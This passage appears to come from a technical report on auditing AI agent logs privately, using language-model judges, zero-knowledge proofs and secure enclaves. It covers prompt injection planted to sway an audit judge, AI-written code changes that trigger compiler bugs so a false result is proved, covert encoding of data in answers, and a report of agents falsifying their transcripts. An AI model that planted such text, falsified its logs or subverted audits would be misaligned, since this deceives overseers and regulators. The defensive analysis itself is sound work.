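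Elkoussy and Perez's language also gives each trace a compliance score between 0 and 1, the weighted share of rules that the trace satisfies. The score is useful for training agents but a poor basis for a verdict. If Rule A is one of twenty equally weighted rules, a session that breaks it can still score 0.95.

### Rule C and language-model judges

Rules A and B are formal, meaning that a program can check them by comparing names, numbers and times, provided the log records the right events. Rule C, which forbids misstating a fee, is semantic, because it depends on what a sentence means. If the agent writes that a transfer cost 12 euros, a program can extract the number and compare it with the tariff. But if the agent says the fee was "roughly a tenth of a per cent" of 14,200 euros, that comes to 14.20 euros, and someone has to decide whether "roughly" covers the 2.20 euro difference. The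 agent could also state the 12 euros correctly but leave out a charge for currency conversion. Kekatos and colleagues say their method cannot check rules about the meaning of free text.

The bank could reduce the problem by having its software insert each fee from the tariff into a standard sentence. A program could then check those sentences exactly. The program would still have to find any other message in which the agent discussed cost in its own words.

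To check whether the agent misstated a fee, the bank could give a language model the tariff, the conversation and the rule, and have it judge. The model could run inside an enclave so that nobody reads the sessions in which it finds no misstatement. A guarantee that the judge ran unaltered would establish what answer it gave, but not that the answer was correct. Elkoussy and Perez asked their judge the same question five times per trace and averaged the answers, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that recurs each time.

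A judge's accuracy on one kind of text doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. Shi and colleagues tested three models trained for a related task, detecting planted instructions, and found high rates of both false alarms and misses on AgentDojo. They suspect that the detectors work well only on text resembling their training data. The bank would therefore have to test its judge on the bank's own sessions. If people confirm that 3,000 sessions state fees correctly and the judge wrongly flags 30 of them, its false-alarm rate is probably between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent. Measuring how many misstatements the judge misses is harder, because a random sample of sessions may contain none. The bank can invent some, but they may be easier to spot than real ones.

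### A million sessions and ten real cases

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct sessions and catches nine out of ten misstatements. That sounds accurate. If the agent misstated a fee in 10 of the quarter's 1,000,000 sessions, the judge finds 9 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that a flagged session contains a real misstatement is

9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0009

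or about 1 in 1,100. For even half of the flags to be right, the judge could make only about nine false alarms in the whole million.

The judge can still reduce the time people spend on review. At five minutes a session, reading the flagged sessions would take about 830 hours, compared with 83,000 for the full log. But the reviewers would see the private business of some 10,000 clients whose sessions contained nothing wrong. If the records must stay closed, the flags alone cannot support a verdict, because a judge with this error rate would flag thousands of sessions even at a faultless bank. They are also a weak basis for estimating the number of misstatements. The measured false-alarm rate of 0.7 to 1.4 per cent means 7,000 to 14,000 false alarms, so even 1,000 real misstatements could be undetectable from the number of flags.

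A second judge would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Both judges would then wrongly flag the same session only about 100 times, and they would still both flag about 8 of the 10 real cases. In practice, an ambiguous sentence is likely to confuse both, especially if they are copies of the same model, so they would share more false alarms than this.

### Who writes the predicate

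Whoever writes the predicate decides what counts as compliance. If the bank chooses approve(p), which checks only that payment p was approved, over approve(p, a), which also checks the approved amount a, its agent can change the amount after approval and still pass every audit.

Most designers of agent policy languages leave this choice to the people who run or use the agent. Wang and colleagues argue that organisations tolerate different levels of risk and need to be able to set their own rules. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform that takes one policy from the agent's supplier and another from the user who submits a task. The bank also knows its own tool names and log fields, and a predicate written without them may never apply. These are good reasons to let a company write the rules that control its agent, but weaker reasons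 to let it write the test that its regulator relies on, because the bank gains from every lenient reading of its duties.

A regulator has no such interest, but it would still have to make choices that the law leaves open. DeYoung and colleagues, who had no stake in the outcome, found that one GLBA clause refers back to the law's own definition of a lawful disclosure, so more than one reading fits the text. They chose the most permissive reading, on the principle that a formula should not add restrictions that are not in the law. A consumer group might have argued for the strictest. Few of the people affected by such a choice will notice it inside a formula, which is a reason to publish the predicate with a plain-language explanation. Publishing Rule A would reveal little, but publishing a rule about fraud checks could show a thief which payments get the least scrutiny.

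The regulator could write the duty and a set of example traces with the required answers, including the cases of the changed amount, the approval from the day before and the split invoice. The bank would then write the code that recognises payments and approvals in its own logs, and an outside assessor would test that code on the live system. If the bank and the regulator both sign the hash of the finished predicate before the quarter begins, neither can switch to a more convenient reading of the duty after seeing the results.

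## Zero-knowledge proofs over a committed log

Once the bank and its regulator have agreed on a predicate, a zero-knowledge proof lets the bank run it on the log privately and send the regulator a short file that proves the result is right. Without the proof, the regulator would have to either run the predicate itself, which requires access to the log, or take the bank's word for the result.

### Three properties and a small example

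A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, here the bank, and a verifier, here the auditor. It has three properties:

- If the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts. Cryptographers call this completeness, but it has nothing to do with whether a log is complete.
- If the statement is false, no prover can make the verifier accept, except with negligible probability. This is soundness.
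- The verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. This is the zero-knowledge property.

Gopalakrishna gives an example small enough to check by hand. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The prover has a secret number, x = 7, and everyone knows y = 2⁷ = 13. With numbers this small anyone can find x by trial, but with numbers hundreds of digits long nobody knows a practical way. The prover shows that it knows x as follows:

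1. It picks a random number, w = 3, and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, e = 5.
3. The prover sends z = w + e·x = 38, which leaves 5 after division by 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2ᶻ equals a·yᵉ. Both sides come to 9, so it accepts.

Someone who doesn't know x can pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. A cheater who expects e = 2 can choose z = 4, work backwards to a = 2, and pass if the guess is right. The chance of a correct guess is 1 in 11 here and negligible at realistic sizes. The verifier learns nothing about x, because anyone can produce a valid-looking record of the exchange the same way, by choosing e and z first and then computing a.

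To avoid exchanging messages with the auditor for every proof, the bank can compute the challenge itself as a hash of its first message. It cannot predict the hash before fixing that message. This technique, the Fiat–Shamir transform, replaces the exchange with a single file that anyone can check at any time.

### The audit claim

For a committed log, the bank proves this statement:

*Given the public root r and the public predicate P, the operator knows a log L such that Root(L) = r and P(L) = true.*

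Cryptographers call a statement proved about committed data a commit-and-prove statement. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) uses such statements to let customers check what a provider charges them for using a language model.

The proof must show that the bank knows a log that obeys Rule A and has the root r, because a proof that such a log merely exists would be worthless. There are far more possible logs than the 2²⁵⁶ possible roots, so such a log almost certainly exists even if the bank's real log breaks the rule. The proof system therefore needs knowledge soundness, a stronger form of soundness under which only a prover that holds such a log can convince the verifier. Since nobody can construct a second log with the same root, the log it holds must be the one the bank committed to.

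The auditor receives the root, the predicate, the proof and usually the number of sessions. The proof covers only what is in the log, so the log could still omit payments or contain invented approvals.

### From program to circuit to proof

Most proof systems require a program to be converted into an arithmetic circuit, which is a list of equations that use only addition and multiplication modulo a large prime p. Each equation is called a constraint.

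Modular arithmetic has no "greater than", so the circuit has to compare an amount with 10,000 indirectly. To show that a payment of 9,000 euros is within the limit, the bank computes 10,000 − 9,000 = 1,000 and supplies the 32 binary digits of the result. The circuit checks that every digit b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the digits represent 1,000. For a payment of 14,200 euros, the difference is −4,200, which modulo p is p − 4,200, a number too large to write in 32 binary digits. The circuit uses comparisons like this to set a flag s to 1 for a large payment, and it sets another flag t to 1 if it finds an earlier approval. Rule A is then the constraint s(1 − t) = 0. An unapproved payment of 14,200 euros gives 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the constraint fails.

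To make a proof, the bank runs the circuit on the log and records every intermediate value. It encodes these values as polynomials, chosen so that all the constraints hold only if one polynomial equation is true everywhere. The bank commits to the polynomials and then reveals their values at a random point, which it derives by hashing the commitments. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. With a degree of about a billion and roughly 2²⁵⁰ possible points, a false equation would pass with a probability of about 2⁻²²⁰. The bank also mixes in random values so that the revealed values leak nothing about the log.

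Checking a proof can take milliseconds even when making it took hours. Some systems, including the widely used Groth16, need a setup step in which someone generates the keys from a secret random number and then destroys the number. Anyone who keeps it can forge proofs, so the bank must not run the setup alone. Other systems need no such secret.

### Proving an ordinary program with a zkVM

Writing circuits by hand is slow and error-prone. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) uses one circuit that represents a whole processor, so it can prove the execution of any program compiled for that processor. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, describe the usual workflow. The developer writes the predicate in an ordinary language, almost always Rust, and compiles it. The zkVM runs the compiled program and records every instruction and memory access in a table. The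 prover then turns the table into a proof. If one row adds two numbers, for example, the circuit must enforce

result = first number + second number (mod 2³²)

as *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) sets out. The verifier checks the proof against the public inputs, the outputs and an identifier of the compiled program, without running the program again.

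Google has used SP1, a popular zkVM, for a similar purpose. According to Tan and colleagues, Google had developed better quantum designs for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography and used a proof to support its claims about them without disclosing them.

The convenience makes proving slower, because the circuit has to account for every instruction. Many zkVMs therefore include precompiles, which are dedicated circuits for computation-heavy operations such as hashing. *zk-X509* (2026), a system for proving facts about identity certificates, uses SP1's precompiles for SHA-256 and for checking RSA signatures. The bank would need something similar if Rule A required employees to sign their approvals.

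A bank should also check that its zkVM hides data. Allen and colleagues point out that people in the blockchain industry often call a proof "ZK" because it is short and quick to check, whether or not it hides the data.

### What Rule A would cost

For a session with 20 events, checking Rule A takes perhaps 2,000 constraints to compare each amount with 10,000 and match payments with earlier approvals. The proof must also show that these events belong to the log with root r, so the circuit has to recompute the hashes, which takes far more constraints.

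SHA-256 works on individual bits, and a circuit needs separate constraints for most of them, about 27,000 for each 64 bytes of data. Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, uses additions and multiplications modulo p and needs about 240 constraints for a similar amount of data.

The amount of computation also depends on how much of each session the circuit hashes. Suppose a session contains 16,384 bytes of text. The bank could give each event a short header with its type, time, reference number, amount and salt, plus a hash of the full text. The circuit would then process only the headers, about 2,048 bytes per session. This works for Rule A if every payment has a truthful header.

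For the speed of proving, Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives a useful measurement. On an Apple M2 computer, a Groth16 prover handled 19,238 constraints in 174 milliseconds and about 73,000 in 750 milliseconds, or roughly 100,000 a second. At that speed, the bank's quarter would take one such computer:

| Data hashed per session | Hash function | Constraints per session | Time per session | Time for 1,000,000 sessions |
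|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | SHA-256 | 6,900,000 | 69 seconds | 800 days |
| Full text | Poseidon | 66,000 | 0.7 seconds | 8 days |
| Headers only | SHA-256 | 866,000 | 9 seconds | 100 days |
| Headers only | Poseidon | 10,000 | 0.1 seconds | 28 hours |

These are rough estimates that leave out smaller computations, such as joining the session hashes into a tree. In the first row, checking the rule accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the work. Even that version would keep only about nine computers busy for the quarter, which a bank can afford. The prover needs the unencrypted log, so it must run on machines the bank trusts with its clients' data.

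Poseidon is much younger than SHA-256 and has had less scrutiny, so a cautious regulator might prefer SHA-256 even though it is slower to prove. The difference in speed is shrinking. In the benchmark *report q1*, Binius, a prover built for bitwise operations, proves a SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes in 103 milliseconds, and two other provers, Spartan2 and Expander, take a little over half a second. If the bank used Binius and hashed only the headers, a million sessions would take about 29 hours with SHA-256, close to the time for Poseidon in the table. Memory can still be an obstacle, since another prover, Plonky2, used 9.42 gigabytes for SHA-256 and about a thousandth of that for Poseidon.

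### Batching and recursion

Each proof has a fixed overhead, which can be much longer than the time needed for the data itself. *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems*, published by the blockchain project Starknet, which has its own provers in the comparison, reports that SP1 took 12.7 seconds to prove a SHA-256 hash of 256 bytes and 13.2 seconds for 512 bytes, an increase of only 4 per cent for twice the data. With its SHA-256 precompile, SP1 took 34 seconds for either size, so the precompile made small proofs slower. At 12.7 seconds each, a million separate proofs would take 147 days, nearly all of it fixed overhead. The bank should therefore put many sessions into each proof.

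One proof for the whole quarter would need too much memory. Recursion avoids this by using proofs that verify other proofs. Suppose the bank divides its log into 977 batches of up to 1,024 sessions. Each batch forms a branch of the Merkle tree with its own root, and the bank proves that every session in it obeys Rule A. A further proof then covers two neighbouring batches. Its circuit verifies both batch proofs, hashes the two roots together and outputs the result as the root of the larger branch. After ten rounds of pairing, only one proof remains for the auditor to check. If its output equals the published root r, the batches cover the whole log.

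Different computers can prove separate batches in parallel, and the bank can prove each day's sessions overnight. Proving becomes harder if an approval can come from an earlier session, because the approval may be in another batch. Each proof must then take as input a commitment to the outstanding approvals and output an updated commitment for the next proof.

### Systems built for agents

No published agent system does all of this for a log of the bank's size. Existing prototypes prove narrower claims.

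zk-MCP, which Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, describe, covers messages that agents exchange through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. After a session, an agent proves how many messages of each type it handled. The circuit accepts messages of up to 64 bytes and recognises eight types. An outside auditor receives the counts, a Poseidon hash of each message and the proof. Jing and Qi tested batches of 1 to 512 messages, settled on eight, and report an overhead below 4.14 per cent. The agent makes its proofs after the conversation has ended, so they don't delay the messages.

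The hashes have no salt, which undermines the system's privacy. Jing and Qi define privacy by a test in which an attacker names two messages and must not be able to tell which one a proof is about. The attacker can win by hashing both and checking which result matches the published hash. The agent also supplies the hashes along with the proof, so it could leave out messages before hashing. Jing and Qi also promise proofs of token use and authentic output, but the circuit they describe checks only the format and type of messages.

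Gopalakrishna's gateway, published in August 2026, checks actions before they happen instead of afterwards. In its main example, a trading agent must show that a client's order is below a $10 million limit without revealing that it is worth $7.35 million. The agent commits to the amount in a way that supports arithmetic, so the gateway can calculate a commitment to the limit minus the amount without knowing the amount. The agent then proves that the amount and the difference each fit in 32 bits. It also ties the proof to one order and one request, so nobody can reuse it.

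A proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1 millisecond to verify on a single virtual processor, and occupies 608 bytes. These figures are for one 32-digit range. The limit check needs two, so it probably takes about twice as long, which is still fast enough to run before every payment. However, an observer who sees a burst of checks can tell that the client is trading.

Gopalakrishna credits the Aegis protocol with the idea of proving policy compliance over agents' private data. Other researchers proposed Aegis in 2025 and evaluated it only in simulation, drawing the proving times from a statistical distribution. The gateway adds working code with measured proving times and a way to carry proofs over two existing agent protocols.

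Zhou's scheme instead checks whether an agent used the model it declared. A replay service runs that model again on the recorded input, and the prover shows that the two outputs have the same character in a large enough share of positions, without revealing either text to the auditor. The circuit for this comparison, which is the one used in the estimate above, has 19,238 constraints for outputs of about 1,000 characters. A circuit that contains a whole transformer, the type of network used in language models, has some 10 billion. The proof does not show that the declared model produced the second output, so the auditor has to trust the replay service.

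The comparison is also fragile, because one extra word near the start shifts every later character, and many models vary their wording even on the most predictable setting. In Zhou's tests, repeated outputs of Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7 per cent of positions, while those of Kimi K2.5 matched in 16.9 per cent. Outputs from different models matched in 11.4 per cent of positions on average.

The proof convinces only one designated verifier. Nobody else has reason to believe it, because that verifier could have used its own key to make an equally convincing fake. The auditor therefore can't use the proof to convince others, which may suit the bank, but a client can't rely on the regulator's copy either.

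*INTCC* (2026) comes closest to the audit claim. It proves that a committed record of a program's execution obeys a policy on where information may flow, which is similar to Rule B. The proof doesn't have to reproduce each step of the execution because a program in an enclave attests to the record. Such proofs are harder to extend to several organisations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that when one agent delegates to another, a proof may have to combine credentials from several issuers, and that no standard exists for doing so without letting someone piece together the hidden information.

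### Proofs that a model produced an output

Rules A and B concern the agent's actions as recorded in the log. If the agent paid 14,200 euros without approval, it broke Rule A whichever model it was running. A proof of model inference instead shows that a model with particular weights (the numbers it learned in training) produced a particular output from a particular input. The prover commits to the weights and the input and proves the whole calculation.

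Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's computation are practical for small models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework that manages the setup, proving and checking for such audits. In its example, a financial institution proves that its approved model calculated a credit score from approved data. Proofs took about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds for a simple statistical model and 0.7 seconds for a small neural network. Five image-recognition networks with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters took between 7.7 and 7.9 seconds. The software had padded all five circuits to the same size, so these times don't show how proving time changes with model size.

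Proofs take much longer for language models. Gopalakrishna puts the best results at about 15 minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, and Zhou cites a system, BAID, that needs about 120 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. Leading commercial models are far larger. Allen and colleagues describe current tools for proving language-model outputs as early-stage infrastructure that cannot yet replace ordinary high-volume serving. These tools also round the model's numbers to fit the circuit, so the proven output can differ from the one the bank's agent received.

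An audit needs such a proof in two situations. The first is when the operator has promised to use a particular model, perhaps one that an evaluator has tested. As Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge, the bank could prove things about the approved model while running another in production, so the proof has to concern outputs in the committed log. If the bank rents its model, only the provider has the weights needed to produce that proof.

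The second case is when a language model judges Rule C, on misstated fees, and the auditor wants assurance that the bank ran the agreed judge unaltered. At 15 minutes a session, a million sessions would occupy about 116 of the test machines for the whole quarter.

Sampling reduces the computation that proofs require. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) sets out a protocol in which the prover commits to its model, the auditor then draws random test cases, and the prover proves the result on those. The commitment comes first because a bank that knew the sample in advance could prepare for it. Allen and colleagues also describe statistical checks that open only a few randomly chosen parts of a calculation and add milliseconds instead of minutes. These checks can detect a provider that has substituted a cheaper model, but nobody has yet shown that they stop one that fabricates the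 whole calculation.

### Circuits that prove the wrong thing

A missing constraint can make a false statement provable. If the programmer forgets b(1 − b) = 0, the check that each digit is 0 or 1, the bank can enter p − 4,200 as a single "digit" and prove that a payment of 14,200 euros is below 10,000. The proof verifies and looks normal. Gopalakrishna tested the gateway against a version of this attack that used a "digit" of 2, and the gateway rejected all 2,000 attempts.

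The proof system beneath a correct circuit can also have bugs. Tan and colleagues report that one such bug allowed a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost Payy, a payments protocol, about 1.9 million dollars.

With a zkVM, the compiler is another weak point, because the proof covers the compiled program and not the source code the auditor reads. Tan and colleagues collected 88 known compiler bugs and found that 48 of them made SP1 produce a wrong output that it would still have proved. Such bugs rarely change a program's output by accident, since 13 existing programs built with faulty and corrected compilers behaved the same on every input they tried.

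A deliberate attacker has better odds. Tan and colleagues asked an AI agent to write harmless-looking changes that would trigger a known compiler bug, at about $40 per project. It succeeded in 11 of 20 projects. Most of the resulting programs merely failed on valid inputs, but four gave a wrong output. Reviewing the source code wouldn't reveal the problem, because the code was correct.

This matters for the bank, whose engineers write the code that recognises payments in its logs. The auditor should choose the compiler, check it against the list of known bugs, build the program independently, and compare the program's identifier with the one in the proof. The auditor could also build the program with a second compiler and test whether both versions give the same answers.

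### Questions outside the predicate

An auditor can request new checks on a log that was committed earlier. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which a model's developer commits to the model's training data and weights, and auditors can later ask the developer to prove the result of any calculation on them. Similarly, if the bank's regulator heard in July that invoices were being split to avoid approval, it could write a predicate to detect them, and the bank could run it against the root published in March, provided it still had the log. However, someone has to suspect a practice before the regulator can write a predicate for it.

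Each answer reveals some information, and an auditor can combine answers to learn more. If an auditor can ask whether a payment is above any amount it chooses, it can halve the range each time and find an amount below 100,000 euros in 17 questions. Even if each proof is zero-knowledge, the answers together disclose the payment. The bank and the auditor therefore need to agree on which questions the auditor may ask, as well as how the bank proves the answers.

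### When the operator cannot produce a proof

If one payment above 10,000 euros lacked approval during the quarter, the bank cannot prove that every such payment had approval, and the auditor receives nothing. If four banks send proofs and a fifth doesn't, the auditor will suspect the fifth of a violation, although its software may have failed. The auditor also cannot tell whether a bank that sends no proof made one unapproved payment or 10,000. Gopalakrishna leaves open whether to block an action or refer it to a person when a proof fails in the gateway.

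The bank can instead prove that there were at most k violations. The circuit assigns each session a 1 if it breaks the rule and a 0 if it doesn't, adds these up, and uses binary digits as before to check that k minus the total is not negative. The recursive proofs carry the running total from batch to batch, which adds little computation. With k = 10, the auditor can't tell the proof of a bank with no violations from that of a bank with seven, but a missing proof suggests that there were more than ten.

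The regulator should set k before the quarter begins. If the bank chooses it afterwards, it will probably choose the smallest number it can prove, which reveals the exact count. The number of unapproved payments is also a poor measure of harm, because ten payments could total 110,000 euros or 50 million, so the predicate can limit their total value as well.

A tolerance also gives the bank less reason to hide a single mistake by leaving it out of the log. But Rule A allows no exceptions, and a regulator that accepts k = 10 has in effect relaxed it. To keep the rule strict, the bank can disclose the sessions that broke it, with an inclusion proof for each, and prove that every other session complied. If three sessions broke the rule, the auditor reads those three and can ask the employees involved what happened, while the other 999,997 remain undisclosed.

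## Running an auditor's questions inside a secure enclave

An enclave avoids the heavy computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires. It runs the predicate on the unencrypted log at close to ordinary speed and keeps both the auditor and the machine's owner from looking inside. The full text of the bank's 1,000,000 sessions is about 16 gigabytes. One processor core could hash that with SHA-256 in about a minute, whereas proving the same hashes would take one computer about 800 days. However, the bank and the auditor have to trust the company that made the chip.

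### Memory encryption, measurement and attestation

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) traces an enclave's protection to secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops. An administrator who copied the memory while the audit was running would get only scrambled data.

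Encryption alone doesn't help the auditor, because the enclave could be running a program that always answers "compliant". The computer therefore measures the software as it loads. Each layer, from the firmware up to the audit program, hashes the next one before starting it. Changing a line of the audit program changes its hash. The chip then signs an attestation that contains three items:

- the measurements, meaning the hashes of all the layers
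- a public key that the enclave generated when it started, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only this enclave can read
- a random number that the auditor has just sent, which shows that the attestation is new.

A measurement is only a string of characters, so the auditor also has to know which program it stands for. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file and so the same measurement. One honest person who rebuilds the program and gets a different result can expose a substitution. Nobody outside the chip maker can check the lowest layers this way, because the chip maker keeps their code secret. Trask and colleagues accept this partly because every customer gets the same version, so an operator cannot alter it to deceive a particular auditor. The measurement has to cover settings as well as code. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about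 TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes settings, loaded after the measurement, through which an insider could have added malicious code.

An enclave protects any program running inside it, even one that sends the log to an outsider. Whoever prepares the software must therefore remove remote logins and restrict outgoing connections. Trask and colleagues argue that, with these precautions properly in place, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to read the data or fake the result. Their argument doesn't cover attacks on the hardware or mistakes in the setup.

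### Checking Rule A in an enclave

For Rule A, which requires human approval of payments above 10,000 euros, an audit could run as follows:

1. The bank and its regulator agree on a program that contains the predicate, the calculation of the log's Merkle root and the exact form of the answer. Each builds the program and notes the measurement.
2. The bank starts the enclave. Both sides request an attestation and check the signature, the random number and the measurement.
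3. The bank encrypts the log with a new key and copies it to the machine. It then encrypts that key so that only the attested enclave can read it. If the measurement is wrong, the bank withholds the key, and the machine holds nothing but unreadable data.
4. The enclave decrypts the log in its protected memory, recomputes the root and compares it with the one the bank published and the witnesses signed. If they differ, it reports the mismatch and stops.
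5. The program checks every session and produces the answer, for example "false: 3 unapproved payments out of 38,000 above the limit".
6. The enclave signs the answer together with the root and the predicate's hash, sends it to both sides, deletes its keys and shuts down.

Without step 4, the bank could feed the enclave a tidied copy of its log. Payments missing from the log stay invisible either way.

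The form of the answer needs as much care as the predicate. A dishonest auditor could write a program that hides a client's balance in the last digits of an innocent-looking count. The bank can rule this out by reading the code, but the auditor may want to keep part of the code secret, such as its own tests for fraud. For such cases, Trask and colleagues propose letting hidden code call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This stops the code from opening a network connection but not from encoding the balance in the answer, so the less of the log the auditor is allowed to see, the shorter the permitted answer should be.

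The bank can also run the predicate on its own copy of the log beforehand and decline to start the enclave if it doesn't like the result. Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off at any time. The regulator therefore needs to set a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

### Agentic Witnessing

An enclave can also run a language model, such as a judge for Rule C, the rule on misstated fees. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) turns this idea into a full protocol. A model acting as a witness inspects private files inside an enclave and answers an outside auditor's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

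The owner of the files first signs a ticket that limits the number of questions, for example to 40, and the number of lookups per question, for example to 50. The owner also hashes every file and gives the witness the list of hashes, so it cannot swap a file during the audit. The witness can list, read and search the files, but they stay on the owner's machine, which carries out each request. Both sides keep a hash chain that starts from the file list and the ticket and covers every lookup and its result. They sign the chain as it grows, so neither can later deny what the witness saw. The auditor's own AI agent breaks a broad question into simple ones and chooses each based on the previous answers. It never receives the reasons for the answers. The witness writes a detailed account of its reasoning but encrypts it so that only the owner can open it, for instance to defend itself in court.

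Rowstron tested the system on the published source code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Two of the five broad questions asked whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. The other three asked whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. An audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 simple questions. The model's computation accounted for at least 96 per cent of the time.

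As a control, Rowstron gave the auditor's agent a wrong paper for each repository. The system correctly answered "no" to both questions about the paper in all 21 cases. This is an easy test, since a wrong paper usually describes a different program. The system also detected an accidental mismatch, which is better evidence of its sensitivity. A draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on the number of questions before those limits were in the code.

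With the right papers, the system gave 37 of the 42 expected "yes" answers, and Rowstron considers the other five correct too. One of those five concerned a paper whose authors keep their experiments in another branch of the repository, which the test didn't include. The system's "no" was correct for the files supplied but misleading about the research, because an auditor who sees only the answer can't tell that the experiments exist elsewhere.

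The three remaining questions had nothing to do with the paper, so changing the paper should not have changed their 63 answers, but 18 changed. Rowstron describes this as less than 20 per cent, which is the share of all 105 answers. It is 29 per cent of the 63 that should have stayed the same. Most of the changes seem to have been in borderline cases, and whether "roughly a tenth of a per cent" misstates a fee is also borderline. Rowstron also had a coding tool with full access to the files check the answers, and it contradicted 11. In one case, the system had reported that a project used insecure home-made cryptography, but the tool found only a standard library. The tool is a weak check because it ran on the same model and had already been given the answers.

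The experiments emulated both the enclave hardware and the attestation because Rowstron's processor did not support an enclave. The model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers, which received everything the witness read. A bank whose agent already runs on Google's models might accept this, since Google has seen those sessions. Any other bank would be disclosing its sessions to a new party. Rowstron also describes a private version, in which a small model runs entirely inside the enclave, but did not evaluate it.

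The data also weren't agent logs. At 50 lookups per question, 40 questions allow 2,000 lookups, but the bank has 1,000,000 sessions, so the witness would have to rely on searches run by the bank's own software. If that software left the unapproved payments out of its results, the witness would detect the omission only if it later opened a file that an earlier search should have found. For a log of this size, the enclave itself would have to hold both the data and the search index.

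### What the 80-bit limit protects

Each answer in Rowstron's system has four possible values and so carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. The limit for a session is therefore

40 questions × 2 bits = 80 bits

This is about as much information as ten typed characters. The limit holds however the auditor phrases the questions, and it prevents the auditor from copying the log, since a single 16,384-byte session contains 131,072 bits.

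But a small amount of information can do a lot of harm. One bit is enough to reveal whether a client paid a psychiatric clinic in March, and 54 bits are enough to reveal a 16-digit card number. An auditor who got the model to use all four answers as a code could work out the amount of a payment below 100,000 euros, in whole euros, with nine questions instead of the 17 needed with yes-or-no answers.

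The limits of separate sessions also add up. Rowstron gives 256-bit encryption keys as an example of what the budget protects, yet four sessions allow 320 bits. Two auditors who share their answers can combine their budgets. Real audits may well need more than one session, because seven of Rowstron's 21 went beyond 40 questions. The bank would have to track a single budget across all auditors and quarters, and decide what happens when it runs out.

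The calculation also leaves out how long an answer takes. In a trial on Rowstron's own code, simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds, and those that needed more lookups took longer. An auditor could therefore learn something about the files from the delay. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, which would bring forty questions to more than 13 hours, but did not implement this.

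A more effective safeguard, which Rowstron mentions as an extension, is to let the owner approve each question before the witness answers it. The bank would refuse the question about the clinic. It could also refuse questions that might embarrass it, so the regulator would need a way to challenge a refusal.

### Text planted to sway the judge

The witness has to read the files, which can contain text addressed to it, such as an instruction to ignore errors and answer "true". Rowstron concedes that the system cannot filter out such text without making the audit less accurate, so it relies on deterrence. The owner must plant the text before the audit, because the list of hashes fixes the files' contents. If the witness reads the text, it enters the hash chain, which the owner signs, so a cheating owner may get a clean result but leaves signed evidence of the attempt.

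However, only the owner can decrypt that evidence, and an auditor who has received a reassuring answer has little reason to go to court for the transcript. Rowstron suggests using one question to ask whether the files contain planted instructions. That might expose a crude attempt, but the planted text was written to manipulate the same model that answers the question. The owner also sees each verdict before the auditor does, because it has to countersign it, and could end the session when a verdict is unfavorable.

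Much of the text in a payment agent's log comes from outsiders. A supplier could put an instruction in an invoice, and the signed transcript would show that the text was in the bank's log but not who put it there. The agent could also write such text itself, just as some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their transcripts.

The bank and the regulator can limit the damage by leaving Rules A and B to an ordinary program, which compares fields and does not act on instructions planted in the logs. For Rule C, the enclave could show the model one session at a time, with only the tariff and the agent's messages to the client. Text planted in one session could then affect only that session's verdict.

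### Attested tests and guardrails

Other researchers have used real enclaves, but for narrower tasks. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the test to the model's owner. Each side encrypts its part and releases the key only to an enclave with the right measurement. The enclave runs the test, outputs a single overall result, and signs a certificate linking that result to hashes of the model and the test. A public log stores the certificate. Users can later use another enclave to confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

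The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's enclaves, which at the time had no access to graphics processors. It handled 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics processor without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 cost on the graphics processor. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares an ordinary processor, without an enclave, with the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and it scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test instead of 58.9.

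At about 4,000 tokens a session, a judge for Rule C would have to process about 4 billion tokens a quarter. One of these enclaves would take about 69 years to do that, while three graphics processors would take less than three months. The judge is therefore practical only on graphics processors that support enclaves, such as Nvidia's H100.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which one to trust. This makes the result more trustworthy but the data less safe, because a flaw in any one enclave exposes the data.

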